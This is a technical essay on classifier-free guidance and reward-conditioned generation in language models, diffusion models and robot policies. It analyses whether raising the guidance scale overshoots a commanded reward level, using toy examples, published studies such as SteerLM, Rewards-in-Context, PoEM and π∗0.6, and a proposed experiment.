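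The overshoot shrinks but persists when both branches are blurred, so a mismatch between a blurred conditioned branch and an exact unconditioned one can't fully explain it. If every command produces outputs that scatter around it with variance v, and the unconditioned branch has the matching variance of 1 + v, the guided mean for a command of 1 is γ(1 + v)/(γ + v). For v = 0.5, this is 1.2 at γ = 2 and approaches 1.5 as γ grows. Commands near the average are more common than high ones, so an output of 1 often comes from a lower command whose output happened to land above it. An output of 1.5 is therefore better evidence of a command of 1 than an output of 1 is.

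A network can also be both blurred and too low on average. If its distribution has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.5, guidance raises the mean to the commanded 1 at γ ≈ 1.67 and to 1.2 at γ = 3. The increase up to 1 corrects the network's error and anything beyond it is overshoot, but the formula doesn't indicate where the correction ends. *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation* (2026) proves that guidance can act as a correction in a simplified transformer that generates images token by token, where one fixed scale reproduces every target image exactly.

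The closest published analysis to the v = 1 row concerns image diffusion. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that the unconditioned branch is usually the cruder of the two, since its samples look much worse. They model it as a single normal distribution, and the conditioned branch as a mixture of several normal distributions with the same spread, whose means are all equally far from the unconditioned mean. Guidance then multiplies each component's offset from the unconditioned mean by γ. It also pulls samples towards the image that generation produces when it starts from zero noise. They prove that this pull has a limited effect, but the offsets keep growing in proportion to γ. They found both effects in large pretrained image generators.

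### A model that has learned only a word rate

Overshoot can also build up one token at a time. Suppose a hotel review contains 100 words of praise or complaint, and its reward is the number of words of praise. Ordinary reviews average 50, and the prompt specifies a reward of 60. The model has learned that reviews with that reward use praise at a rate of 0.6 instead of 0.5. It doesn't keep count of what it has written, so it chooses each word independently.

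The odds of praise are 1 in the unconditioned branch and 1.5 in the conditioned branch, so the guided odds are 1.5^γ.

| γ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of praise | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.88 |

The user who asked for 60 words of praise gets about 69 at γ = 2 and 88 at γ = 5. The number of words of praise has a variance of 25 in unconditioned reviews and 24 in conditioned ones, so v is 0.96, very close to the v = 1 case. The earlier formula also gives 69 words at γ = 2.

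A model that does keep count of its praise gives further praise a probability of 0 after 60 words of it, and guidance can't raise that probability. When every remaining word must be praise to reach 60, the model gives complaint a probability of 0. Its reviews therefore contain exactly 60 words of praise at any γ above 0, and guidance only moves the praise towards the beginning. At γ = 2, for example, the odds that the first word is praise are 2.25 instead of 1.5.

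Real language models are probably somewhere in between. They condition on the text so far, and may add less praise once a review is positive enough. The overshoot argument depends more on how much they do this for toxicity or politeness than on anything in the guidance formula, and we can't derive that mathematically.

A cautious user could keep γ between 0 and 1. The guided rate then lies between the rates of the two branches, so guidance can't overshoot in this example unless plain conditioning already does. But a scale below 1 gives up the amplification that was the reason for using guidance, and it increases the shortfall of a model that already falls short of the command at γ = 1.

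### Normalising at every token

The first section noted that the sampler normalises at every token, and a little algebra gives the effect on whole texts. Write u and c for the probabilities that the unconditioned and conditioned branches give to a token. Its guided probability is

u^(1 − γ) × c^γ / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerator over the whole vocabulary. For "The room was" in the first section, Z at γ = 2 was 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.033, or about 1.33.

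Z is never below 1 when γ is at least 1. It equals the average of (c/u)^γ over tokens drawn from the unconditioned branch. The plain ratio c/u averages 1, because the conditioned probabilities add up to 1. For γ of at least 1, x^γ is convex over positive x, so by Jensen's inequality (c/u)^γ averages at least 1. For γ above 1, Z equals 1 only where the two branches give every token the same probability.

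Multiplying along a text of T tokens gives its probability under guidance:

u(text)^(1 − γ) × c(text)^γ / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

The ideal distribution divides the same numerator by a single constant. Compared with it, token-by-token guidance underweights texts that contain points where the branches disagree strongly.

Guidance gives too little weight to texts that start unpromisingly and reach the top bin only late, as openings A and B from the first section show. Of the unconditioned texts that open with A, 30% reach the top bin, against 10% for B. Guidance at γ = 2 opens with A 90% of the time, while the ideal is 75%. If the rest of the text counts as a single step, Z is 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 after A and 1/0.1 = 10 after B. Multiplying the guided shares by these constants gives 0.9 × 3.3 ≈ 3 for A and 0.1 × 10 = 1 for B, which is the ideal 75 to 25 ratio.

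Published derivations often leave these constants out. Sanchez and colleagues derive the whole-text formula from the token formula using proportionality signs, which hides that the omitted factor varies from text to text. In *Progress by Pieces*, Park, Jang and colleagues (2025) take the same step for images generated token by token, just after warning that the corresponding claim fails for diffusion. *Cola2* (2026), however, states that reweighting tokens gives no such guarantee for the complete output.

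The omission has practical reasons. *Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that computing the exact constant for a sequence of L tokens from a vocabulary of N could require summing over N^L sequences. A program can instead generate many texts and weight each by the product of its Zs. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes a version that updates the weights after every token.

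Studies differ on how much the correction matters. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) reports that uncorrected token-by-token sampling approximated the whole-text distribution much worse in every domain tested, and that methods targeting that distribution performed best.

Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, found that weighting responses by their Zs changed the average reward by at most 0.03 standard deviations. They trained copies of Qwen3-0.6B by reinforcement learning, each on a different reward, and combined them by adding each copy's scaled logit difference from the original model. This is the guidance formula with several conditioned branches. They tested mixtures of two, four and eight rewards at two strengths each, with 64 responses to each of 16 prompts. In all six cases, the weighted distribution was further than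 the unweighted one from a model trained directly on the mixed reward.

That result is limited because the responses were only 96 tokens long and, at the strongest setting, the weighting left the equivalent of about 7 useful responses out of 64. Control methods also often impose hard constraints, such as a required grammar, that can rule out a text near its end. These constraints probably make the Zs vary more than the style rewards in *PoEM* do. Still, normalisation at every token mainly affects which texts reach a given reward, so it only weakly supports the claim that they overshoot it.

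### What guided diffusion models produce

Diffusion models have a related problem. They generate samples by gradually removing noise, and guidance applies the formula at each noise level. Tilting the noisy distributions gives a different result from adding noise to the ideal tilted distribution, so the guided steps don't produce that ideal distribution.

*Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) works out an example exactly. The output equals the command plus normal noise of variance 1, and the commands have mean 0 and variance 1. For a command of 0 at γ = 3, the ideal variance is 0.50. A sampler that adds fresh noise at each step gives 0.39, and a deterministic sampler gives 0.25. All three have a mean of 0 because the command equals the unconditioned average.

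Guidance does shift the mean when the command is 1. The formula for two blurred branches with v = 1 gives an ideal mean of 2γ/(γ + 1), which is 1.5 at γ = 3. Solving the deterministic sampler's equation for the same command and scale gives a mean of 2.0. Half of the overshoot therefore comes from guidance's target distribution and half from the sampler.

Bradley and Nakkiran also show that, in the limit of small steps, each guided step of the noisy sampler combines an ordinary conditioned denoising step with a random step towards a tilted version of the current noisy distribution. The random step uses a scale of 2γ − 1, so setting γ = 3 applies a tilt of 5 at every noise level.

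Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, studied a case that resembles a deterministic reward scorer. Two classes occupy separate intervals on either side of zero, so any output belongs to one class with certainty, and the ideal distribution is the same at every positive γ. Yet they prove that strong guidance towards the positive class concentrates samples near the end of its interval farthest from the other class. For two overlapping normal distributions centred on 1 and −1, they prove that almost every guided sample exceeds the square root of γ − 1 once γ is large, although the target class is centred on 1.

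With exact branches, the samples in the separate-interval case end up inside the interval, which limits the overshoot. This limit can fail when the branches contain errors. Chidambaram and colleagues show that, however small the error, there are cases in which a large enough γ sends samples outside the data altogether. A guided sample first moves beyond the edge of the data and then returns, and an error beyond the edge can stop it from returning. Users of image models see a milder form of this, and *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) lists oversaturated colours among the common effects of scales above 1.

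These proofs use positions on a continuous line, and tokens have no such geometry. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (He, Rojas and Tao, 2025) analyses models that start with every token hidden and reveal them gradually, a design that some language models use. Guidance samples the ideal distribution exactly when there is one token, but with two tokens it samples the ideal distribution multiplied by a factor that depends on the normalising constants. This factor combines the constants for both orders because the model may reveal either token first.

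The drift to the far edge doesn't appear in the one-token case studied by He and colleagues. If the commanded class shares no outputs with the others, guidance leaves its distribution unchanged at every scale. If the classes overlap, guidance moves probability from the shared outputs to those that only the commanded class produces. With two tokens, guidance changes nothing when the classes share no tokens at either position. In both the one-token and two-token cases, exact branches keep the output inside the commanded class. This is the best theoretical reply to the overshoot view from a model close to language, but He and colleagues assume exact branches throughout and leave the effect of errors to future work.

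### The branch that guidance subtracts

Whether the formula favours a middle reward level depends on which branch it subtracts. An exact unconditioned branch is the average of the conditioned branches over all labels, which keeps the implied classifier at or below 1. For a middle command, the implied classifier also peaks in the middle. In the noisy-label example, it falls off on both sides of the commanded level, so raising γ draws outputs towards that level from above and below.

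Subtracting a low-reward branch removes that peak, as the previous section showed for labels of 1 and −1. A text that scores 3 then gets more weight than one that scores 1, although the commanded reward is 1. The table gives the mean reward when guidance starts from the branch it subtracts.

| γ | Unconditioned branch subtracted | Branch for a label of −1 subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
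| 2 | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 4.50 |

In the right-hand column, the mean reward passes the commanded reward at γ = 1.5 and moves further past it as γ increases. Both branches are exact here, so better training wouldn't remove the overshoot.

With a yes-or-no label, guidance amplifies the probability of "good" when the subtracted prompt is empty, and the odds of good against bad when the subtracted prompt is a "bad" one. Take two texts whose probabilities of deserving a "good" label are 0.99 and 0.999. The second text's probability is higher by a factor of only 1.009 and can barely rise further. Its odds are higher by a factor of about 10, and they grow by about another factor of 10 for a text at 0.9999. In image generation, *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* lists both the empty string and phrases such as "bad quality, deformed"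 as common choices for the subtracted prompt, so subtracting a "bad" prompt is ordinary practice.

Using an unconditioned branch doesn't guarantee a preferred reward level either, if the label has none. In the robot experiments of Rho and colleagues, the label meant "among the best 40% of recent attempts". A better attempt is always at least as likely to earn that label, so the implied classifier doesn't peak at any level below the best behaviour. After several rounds of guidance, a real robot arm threw a cube about 4.5 times as far as at the start. A user who wanted it thrown twice as far would have had to stop the rounds at the right moment.

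The ratio between learned branches can lack a peak even when the label's true probability has one. Next-token training fits each branch to its own examples, and nothing in the loss makes the conditioned branches average to the unconditioned one. The word-rate model shows how severe the problem can be. The label's prior is about 1.1%, the share of ordinary reviews with exactly 60 words of praise. For a review with k words of praise, the ratio of the conditioned branch's probability to the unconditioned branch's is 1.2^k × 0.8^(100 − k). Multiplying this ratio by the prior gives the implied probability that the review contains exactly 60 words of praise.

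| Words of praise | True probability of the label | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 70 | 0 | 4.7 |
| 80 | 0 | 270 |

The branches assign the commanded review a low score, and reviews that break the command get scores outside the valid range for a probability. Each branch is reasonable on its own, since both have the right average rate. The impossible values appear only in the ratio, which γ amplifies. The same ratio can become very large on individual rare tokens, which mainly affects fluency.

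*PoEM* contains the most direct language-model evidence, though it uses separately trained models rather than reward tokens for conditioning. Hamidieh and colleagues combined a model trained to make correct software tool calls with one trained to keep its reasoning short, to predict the result of training on correctness plus w times brevity. The combination multiplies the brevity model's logit difference by w, so w acts as the guidance scale. At the two largest values of w, 2.26 and 4, the combined model wrote shorter reasoning than the model actually trained on the mixture. The reward didn't reflect this difference because the brevity score was the same for any reasoning between 1 and 168 words.

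In other experiments in the same paper, by contrast, adding the weighted logit differences without extra scaling undershot the trained model's reward. These experiments used mixtures of simple text measures, such as readability and vocabulary diversity, and the shortfall grew as the mixture included more measures, because the separate models' logit differences partly cancel. Hamidieh and colleagues calculated a larger scale from the size of the logit differences, without using the target, and recovered a median of 83 to 100% of the reward gain. With learned reward models as scorers, the combinations needed no extra scaling and reached 78 to 108% of the gain.

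They applied the same calculation to the tool-calling models after dividing the weights by their sum. At every value of w, the result was closer to the trained model's behaviour than either separate model was, but it recovered less of the reward gain as w grew.

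## The view that the reward condition, not the scale, should set the level

On this view, a user who wants a particular level of reward should state it in the prompt and leave γ at 1. If the outputs miss that level, the developer should fix the labels or the training, because a larger γ amplifies the network's mistakes along with everything else it has learned. The argument starts from the exact case in the first section, where conditioning alone already produces the requested level.

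### Strings with exactly one a

Suppose a model writes three-letter strings in which each letter is a or b with equal probability, and the command is "exactly one a". Only abb, bab and bba satisfy the command. They are equally likely without it, so an exact conditioned branch writes each a third of the time.

The conditioned branch gives an opening *a* probability 1/3 and an opening *b* probability 2/3, while the unconditioned branch gives each letter 1/2. At γ = 2, guidance gives *a* the weight 1/2 × (2/3)² = 2/9 and *b* the weight 1/2 × (4/3)² = 8/9, so only 20% of strings open with *a*. After an opening *b*, the two branches agree on the second letter, so guidance changes nothing. Once the string contains an *a*, the conditioned branch assigns probability 0 to another *a*, which stays 0 when raised to any positive power.

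| γ | a comes first | a comes second | a comes third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Every string in every row obeys the command. Raising γ can't improve on that, and it makes the position of the a less even.

### What it means when the scale helps anyway

In theory, the scale should have no effect with CFGRL's binary label, yet Frans and colleagues found that varying it could improve performance. They mention that a different weighting function would make the ideal policy depend properly on the scale, but they kept the binary label for simplicity.

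Model error is the obvious explanation, but whether guidance helps depends on the kind of error. One string model is correct except that, where only one letter would obey the command, it still gives the other letter a probability of 0.1. Like the word-rate model of the previous section, a second model doesn't keep count, and it assigns probability 1/3 to the letter a at every position. Both models have an exact unconditioned branch. The table gives the share of strings with exactly one a.

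| γ | Exact model | Model that leaks 10% | Model that doesn't count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 87% | 44% |
| 2 | 100% | 98.5% | 38% |
| 3 | 100% | 99.8% | 26% |

Guidance almost repairs the leak, because it squares or cubes the 1-to-9 odds of a wrong letter. It makes the model that doesn't count worse, lowering the average number of a's from 1 to 0.6 and then to 0.33. So a gain at γ = 2 suggests that the model is inexact in a way that amplification happens to reduce. It doesn't show that γ = 2 would help with a different command, let alone a different model.

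CFGRL's gains are also weaker evidence of network error than they seem. Its policies are flow models, which are closely related to the diffusion models in which Chidambaram and colleagues proved a drift towards the far edge of the commanded class, even with exact branches. If the best actions lie near that edge, raising γ will increase reward even if the network has no error. Going too far in that direction counts as success, because the robot should earn as much reward as possible. Token-by-token guidance can also shift outputs within the commanded class, as the strings show, but with exact branches the outputs never leave it.

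### A robot policy that tunes the threshold

The robotics company Physical Intelligence chose to tune the condition. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that controls real robot arms from camera images and a written instruction. It folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. The training text includes either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" before each action, and the prompt contains the positive version at run time.

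A second network estimates how many steps remain until the task succeeds, and an action's advantage comes from the change in that estimate. The label is positive if the advantage exceeds a threshold the developers set for each task. In pretraining, they chose thresholds that made about 30% of the demonstration data positive. In later rounds, they generally made about 40% of the robot's own attempts positive, but only 10% for T-shirts and shorts, because training on good demonstrations had produced a policy that usually succeeded but worked slowly.

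A stricter threshold raises the level that plain conditioning targets. If advantages followed a standard normal distribution and the network were exact, conditioning on the positive label would yield an average advantage of 0.97 when the label covers the top 40% of actions, 1.16 for the top 30% and 1.75 for the top 10%. Guidance would not change these three averages.

CFGRL fixed the threshold at 0 and tuned the scale. Amin and colleagues object that high scales can drive actions "to the corners of its support", meaning the extremes of what the policy has learned to do, which makes the movements too aggressive. They also object that guidance would leave the autoregressive part of their model unchanged. This second objection is specific to their robot's design, in which a separate component generates the continuous movements. It does not apply to language models, where guidance acts directly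 on the tokens.

They kept guidance as an option. They left out the advantage label in 30% of training examples so that the network could also supply an unconditioned branch. Their default was γ = 1, but they report combining the threshold with moderate scales of 1.5 to 2.5 "where useful".

Training on the robot's own experience more than doubled successful completions per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with fine-tuning only on demonstrations. The final policy succeeded more than 90% of the time on every main task except varied laundry. In a stricter test, where a T-shirt had to end up with its collar centred and facing up, the success rate reached 97% after two rounds of 600 attempts each.

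These figures measure the whole method, including the new data and, on some tasks, human corrections, which were always labeled positive. Amin and colleagues also compared it with two other ways of training on the same data, and both gave much lower throughput. But none of these comparisons is between a stricter threshold and a larger γ, so the preference for thresholds is based mostly on the developers' experience of what was easier to get working.

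The threshold is also less flexible than a reward token. Changing it means relabelling the data and retraining, whereas a user can change γ or choose a different bin for each prompt. And as in CFGRL, the goal is for the robot to perform as well as it can, not to match a chosen level such as the 60th percentile.

### SteerLM and the numbers in the prompt

Language models trained on several reward levels let the user request a particular level in the prompt. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, put a list of scores in the prompt, such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9". Each of the seven attributes has an integer scale from 0 to 9, and the method uses no guidance.

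Training has four steps. First, a language model learns to predict human ratings of responses in Open Assistant, a public dataset of 48,800 rated conversations. It then predicts scores for the training responses, including 348,600 conversations from a dataset without such ratings. Next, a second model learns to write each response given the user's request and the predicted scores. Finally, the developers ask the second model for responses with a quality of 9, have the first model score them, and train the second model again on the scored responses.

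The last step labels each response with the score it earned, which may differ from the score in its prompt. If the prompt specifies a 9 and the response earns a 6, the response becomes an example of a 6. This brings commanded and achieved scores closer together, at least as the scoring model judges them, and adds data at the high end of the scale.

Dong and colleagues tested the finished models on 80 prompts, with quality and helpfulness set to 9 and everything else to 0. GPT-4 graded the answers. The 43-billion-parameter model scored 104.2% of ChatGPT 3.5's total, and a 13-billion-parameter version scored 102.6%. This is good evidence that conditioning alone can produce competitive answers. But the benchmark used only the ends of each scale, so it doesn't show whether asking for a 6 produces an answer rated 6.

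The follow-up paper, *HelpSteer2* (2024), gives a reason to doubt this view. It notes that the original SteerLM training does not explicitly enforce the requested attribute values. The revised method, SteerLM 2.0, samples several responses from the original model and trains a new one to approximate the ideal conditional distribution, using a KL loss to measure the gap. That ideal is derived from a separate model that predicts the attributes of a finished response, and this model's predictions correct the conditioned branch. Guidance uses only the classifier implied by its branches, which inherits their errors.

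Plain conditioning can also move a model far from where it started. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its version of SteerLM moved far from the initial model and reached a very large perplexity, a measure of how improbable its text is. That version was trained differently from Dong and colleagues' original models, so the result may not apply to them.

### Rewards to one decimal place

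*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses a much finer scale. It scores every response with several reward models, for qualities including helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. It then rescales each reward to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and writes the values in the prompt to one decimal place. The main model is Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

For single rewards, they plotted the requested value against the value obtained on test prompts and found a positive correlation. This is the kind of evidence the view needs, because it compares the two values directly in a language model without amplification. But correlation is a weak test of whether the model reaches the requested value. A model whose reward rose by only 0.3 for every 1.0 requested would show a perfect correlation while missing nearly every target.

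How closely the achieved reward matches the requested one matters less for Rewards-in-Context, whose main experiments measure how good a trade-off between rewards the model can reach. A user states how much each reward matters, and a formula converts those preferences into values for the prompt. The formula treats achieved reward as a roughly linear function of the requested value, from the lowest reward to the highest. The model reached better trade-offs than reinforcement learning trained separately for each set of preferences, and used 153 GPU hours against 1,477.

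They also tried the method on an image generator, this time with guidance. The prompts included requested values for beauty and compressibility, and the guidance scale stayed at 7.5. Changing the requested values moved the average scores along the trade-off between the two. This result is for images, but it shows that a developer can use a large fixed scale and still set the level with the condition.

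### Making the model rely on its condition

A language model may make little use of its reward label because the text so far already contains most of the same information. If the first half of a review is glowing, a positive label hardly improves the prediction of the next word, so training does little to strengthen the label's effect. Guidance compensates by amplifying the model's weak response to the label, but a developer can instead train the model to respond more strongly.

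Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, do this during pretraining. They extend the "good" and "bad" tokens of Korbak and colleagues to 844 features of meaning, which the prompt can require or forbid. They also splice together segments from different documents, so that the preceding text is less useful for predicting what comes next and the labels are more useful. A separate encoder reads the labels, and the text can't alter the encoder's output.

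Castillo and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model could be steered more strongly than a similar-sized Pythia model and about as well as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and its steering was much harder to override with adversarial prompts than that of either. However, its labels record only whether a feature is active at any token in a segment, not how much of it there is, so one joke and ten jokes can get the same label. The results show how to make a condition hard for a model to ignore, but leave open whether the same training would make a model hit the fourth of five reward levels.

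### Noisy labels

In the earlier example of noisy labels, a command of 1 gave an average true reward of only 0.50 without amplification (γ = 1). A defender of this view can reply that the user should have asked for 2. The average true reward is cγ/(γ + v), where c is the command and v is the variance of the noise (1 in the table), so a larger c can make up the shortfall without raising γ.

| Command | γ | Average true reward | Standard deviation |
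|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 1.25 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

The command can correct the average without amplification, but it does not change the spread. A larger γ still helps a user who needs each output, not just the average, to be close to 1. When labels are noisy, it is probably best to set the level with the command and the precision with the scale. This requires the user to know v or to measure what each command achieves.

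SteerLM deals with label noise before training. Human raters misread instructions and differ in how strictly they grade, so Dong and colleagues replace even the human ratings with the prediction model's most likely score. The label then depends only on the request and the response, as the exact case requires. However, the language model also learns any systematic mistake in the prediction model as part of what the command means.

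### Coarse bins

The reward condition can only specify levels that have labels. Suppose rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the developer divides them into five equally populated bins. Exact conditioning gives an average reward of 0.53 for the fourth bin and 1.40 for the fifth, so no single token gives an average of 1.0. Choosing between those two tokens at random for each output could produce that average, but many individual outputs would be far from it. Exact guidance wouldn't help either, since it keeps outputs inside the chosen bin. With real branches, adjusting γ might move the average to 1.0, but only by trial and error.

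Finer labels close the gap but leave fewer examples of each label. *HelpSteer* (2023) applied the SteerLM recipe to Llama 2 with five values per attribute. Rewards-in-Context allows about 80, and its assistant dataset has 160,000 prompts with responses. If the rewards are roughly normal, about 860 of those responses would be labelled 2.0, about 70 would be labelled 3.0, and two would be labelled 4.0. A network can probably generalise better between neighbouring numbers than between unrelated tokens. Yang and colleagues argue for this, suggesting that SteerLM's few discrete values may limit how well a model extrapolates to higher rewards. Still, their formula can set the requested reward to about 4, where the model has almost no examples to learn from.

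### Rare combinations

Commands that combine several high rewards are even rarer. Two independent rewards would both exceed 2 in only about 80 of 160,000 responses, and helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict, so the true number is likely lower. Reward-weighted guidance worked better than direct conditioning for the rare combinations in Peysakhovich and Berman's molecule experiment, but ordinary guidance doesn't have this advantage because it takes its direction from the conditioned branch, which is the branch the model has learned worst when the command is rare.

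Yang and colleagues respond by generating the missing examples. They ask the trained model for the maximum on every reward except one, which they set at random, and collect 20,000 responses. They score the responses with the reward models and discard any that fall below the 70th percentile on every reward. They then train the model further on the rest, along with original examples that pass the same filter. Training on the original data alone already gave a good range of trade-offs between rewards. Each extra round improved it and took about 50 GPU hours.

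## Whether achieved reward follows the commanded level

Most of the experiments described so far fix the commanded reward, raise γ and check whether the achieved reward rises. This could be called a direction test, and it suits a user who wants as much reward as possible. A user who wants the fourth of five reward bins needs a level test, which checks whether the achieved reward matches the commanded reward for several commands.

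A model that writes the most positive review it can whenever γ is above 2 passes the direction test but fails the level test at every commanded level except the highest.

Success rates usually show only whether reward moved in the intended direction, not whether it matched the commanded level. In the CFGRL tasks, for example, the robot had to reach a goal, and a robot can't reach a goal too well. Toxicity scores have the same limitation when the user wants the lowest possible score. In both cases, the only measurable error is falling short, so overshoot is counted as success.

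### A claim of direct control

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) describes a method, ConG, in which a small model writes training text for a larger one. It contrasts two versions of the small model, one from before preference training and one from after it. The logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, times a constant, serves as an "implicit reward", since preference training raises the probability of text that people or reward models prefer. At each step, the program scores a token as

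(1 − α) × log(aligned / original) + α × log(aligned)

and the paper claims that α offers "direct control over the implicit reward level". Dividing the score by α gives log(original) + (1/α) × [log(aligned) − log(original)], which is the guidance formula with γ = 1/α. The division doesn't change which token scores highest, and the experiments always pick the highest-scoring token. So, apart from a plausibility mask and a penalty on repetition, α = 1 is plain use of the aligned model, α = 0.5 is γ = 2, and γ grows without limit as α approaches 0.

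The paper gives a proof and a measurement. The proof shows only that implicit reward never falls as α decreases, and partway through it mistakenly drops the factor of α from the second term of the score. The altered formula is guidance with γ = 2 − α, for which the result holds at each token.

For the original formula, the result can fail if the program samples tokens at random. Suppose the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the aligned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Lowering α from 1 to 0 reduces the first token's probability from 0.90 to 0.69 and the average implicit reward from 0.04 to −0.13. The result holds for a single step if the program always takes the top token, as it did in the experiments. Neither argument covers whole texts, because an early choice changes the text that later steps depend on.

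The measurements used 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Qwen. Implicit reward fell steadily as α rose, which isn't surprising, since a small α puts more weight on the log-ratio. The explicit reward, which was more informative, stayed fairly high for α between 0 and 0.5 and dropped sharply above that. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* attributes the drop to too much weight on the contrastive term, but in its own formula a large α gives that term less weight.

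Explicit reward rose as γ increased from 1 to 2, then roughly levelled off. In Peysakhovich and Berman's sweep, reward-weighted guidance on molecules stopped improving at the same point. That may be a coincidence, but both methods restrict the permitted tokens, which limits what a larger scale can change.

ConG therefore passes the direction test up to about γ = 2. Nobody set a target for either reward and checked whether the text met it, so "control over the level" here means only a trend in the rewards. A grid search chose α = 0.5 for the Qwen model and 0.4 for the Llama model, which correspond to γ = 2 and γ = 2.5. These settings were enough for the method's purpose, as Qwen2.5-7B's average score on two benchmarks rose from 35.2 to 52.7 after training on the contrastive text and a further round of preference training.

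### A grid of commands and scales

An experiment to separate the three views would take one model with five reward tokens and generate text for every combination of command and scale, with γ at 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 5. Generating 20 outputs for each of 100 prompts per combination would produce 50,000 outputs, which is feasible with a small model. The training data should include enough examples without a reward token to train the unconditioned branch well.

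For each cell, the experimenters would report the bias (average achieved reward minus commanded reward) and the spread of the outputs. For each γ, they would also fit a line to achieved reward against commanded reward and report its slope. A slope of 1 means that commanding one more unit of reward raises achieved reward by one unit on average.

The scorer's raw scores are better than bin numbers for measuring whether achieved reward follows the commanded level. Suppose there are five bins, and guidance sends every request for bin 4 to bin 5 and every request for bin 2 to bin 1, but gets the others right. The average bias is zero and the slope of achieved bin against commanded bin is 1.2, although two of the five commands always miss. Bin numbers also hide overshoot in the outer bins, because no output can land above bin 5 or below bin 1. With raw scores, the target for each reward token could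 be the average score of the training texts that carried it.

The examples in earlier sections give definite predictions for the slope. They all assume that unconditioned rewards have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

| Source of error | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noisy labels | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Conditioned branch too spread out | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
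| Conditioned branch too low and too spread out | 0.80 | 1.07 | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| Noisy labels, low-reward branch subtracted | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.50 |

If the scale gives usable control, the slope should start below 1 and climb smoothly towards it, as in the second row. Under the overshoot view, the slope should pass 1 and keep rising.

On the view that the condition should set the level, the slope at γ = 1 is either close to 1 or steady enough to correct in the prompt. With a slope of 0.8, a user who wants 1.0 can ask for 1.25. Larger scales should not reliably improve results across commands. The fourth row would partly support all three views, because increasing the scale first corrects an undershoot and then causes an overshoot, while a different command would have corrected the average without an undershoot or overshoot.

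The slope alone doesn't show whether achieved reward matches the commanded level. In the last row, the slope is exactly 1 at γ = 2, but achieved reward averages 0.5 above each commanded level. Subtracting a low-reward branch raises reward even when the commanded level is average, and this shift appears only in the bias.

The spread doesn't distinguish the views either, because the second, third and fourth rows have the same standard deviation at each scale. In all three, it falls from 0.71 at γ = 1 to 0.41 at γ = 5. Outputs that cluster more tightly as γ rises may therefore still be centered on the wrong level.

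### What experiments on language models cover

No published study seems to have run this grid on a language model with reward tokens, or even tested one middle-level command with γ > 1. One likely reason is that few developers use guidance with language models.

There is some evidence for the γ = 1 column. Rewards-in-Context found a positive correlation between commanded and achieved reward, but the correlation doesn't give the slope. Peysakhovich and Berman's molecule model passed a more direct test. Its prompts set many properties at various levels, and its molecules usually matched them on the first attempt, and almost perfectly when the best of 16 attempts counted. But Peysakhovich and Berman used scales above 1 only when optimizing a reward function, and they didn't compare requested and achieved properties there.

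The design closest to the grid comes from work on graded attributes, such as how angry or formal a text is. In *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2024) set levels from 0 to 9 for anger, happiness, formality, understandability and conciseness. Their 1,500 questions were open-ended enough to allow answers at every level.

Conciseness is measured by word count. For the other four attributes, GPT-4 compared pairs of sentences and picked the one that was, for example, angrier. An Elo system, as used in chess, turned its choices into ratings. "I respect your opinion" is an example of anger level 3, and "I won't tolerate this madness!" is an example of level 9. Human annotators picked the higher-rated sentence about as often as the ratings predicted.

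Zhou and colleagues compared two ways of setting the level. One puts a phrase such as "slightly relaxed" in the prompt. The other, representation engineering, adds a vector for the attribute to the model's internal activations, with a strength that varies by level. The phrase corresponds to the condition in guidance and the strength to γ, although neither method is guidance. For both, they tried 20 candidate settings on held-out questions and kept the best sequence for each model and attribute.

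Averaged over the five attributes, prompting missed the target by 0.96 on Llama 2 7B, and adding a vector missed it by 1.72. The errors were 1.04 and 1.37 on Llama 2 13B, and 1.65 and 1.66 on Mistral 7B. The unit appears to be one level of the ten-level scale. These results mildly support setting the level through the condition, though adding a vector to activations may behave differently from scaling a logit difference.

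GPT-4, which the researchers could only prompt, had the lowest average error, at 0.63. But for every attribute, individual answers at the same commanded level had a standard deviation of more than 1. So a user could expect the average answer to fall within one level of the request, but not every individual answer.

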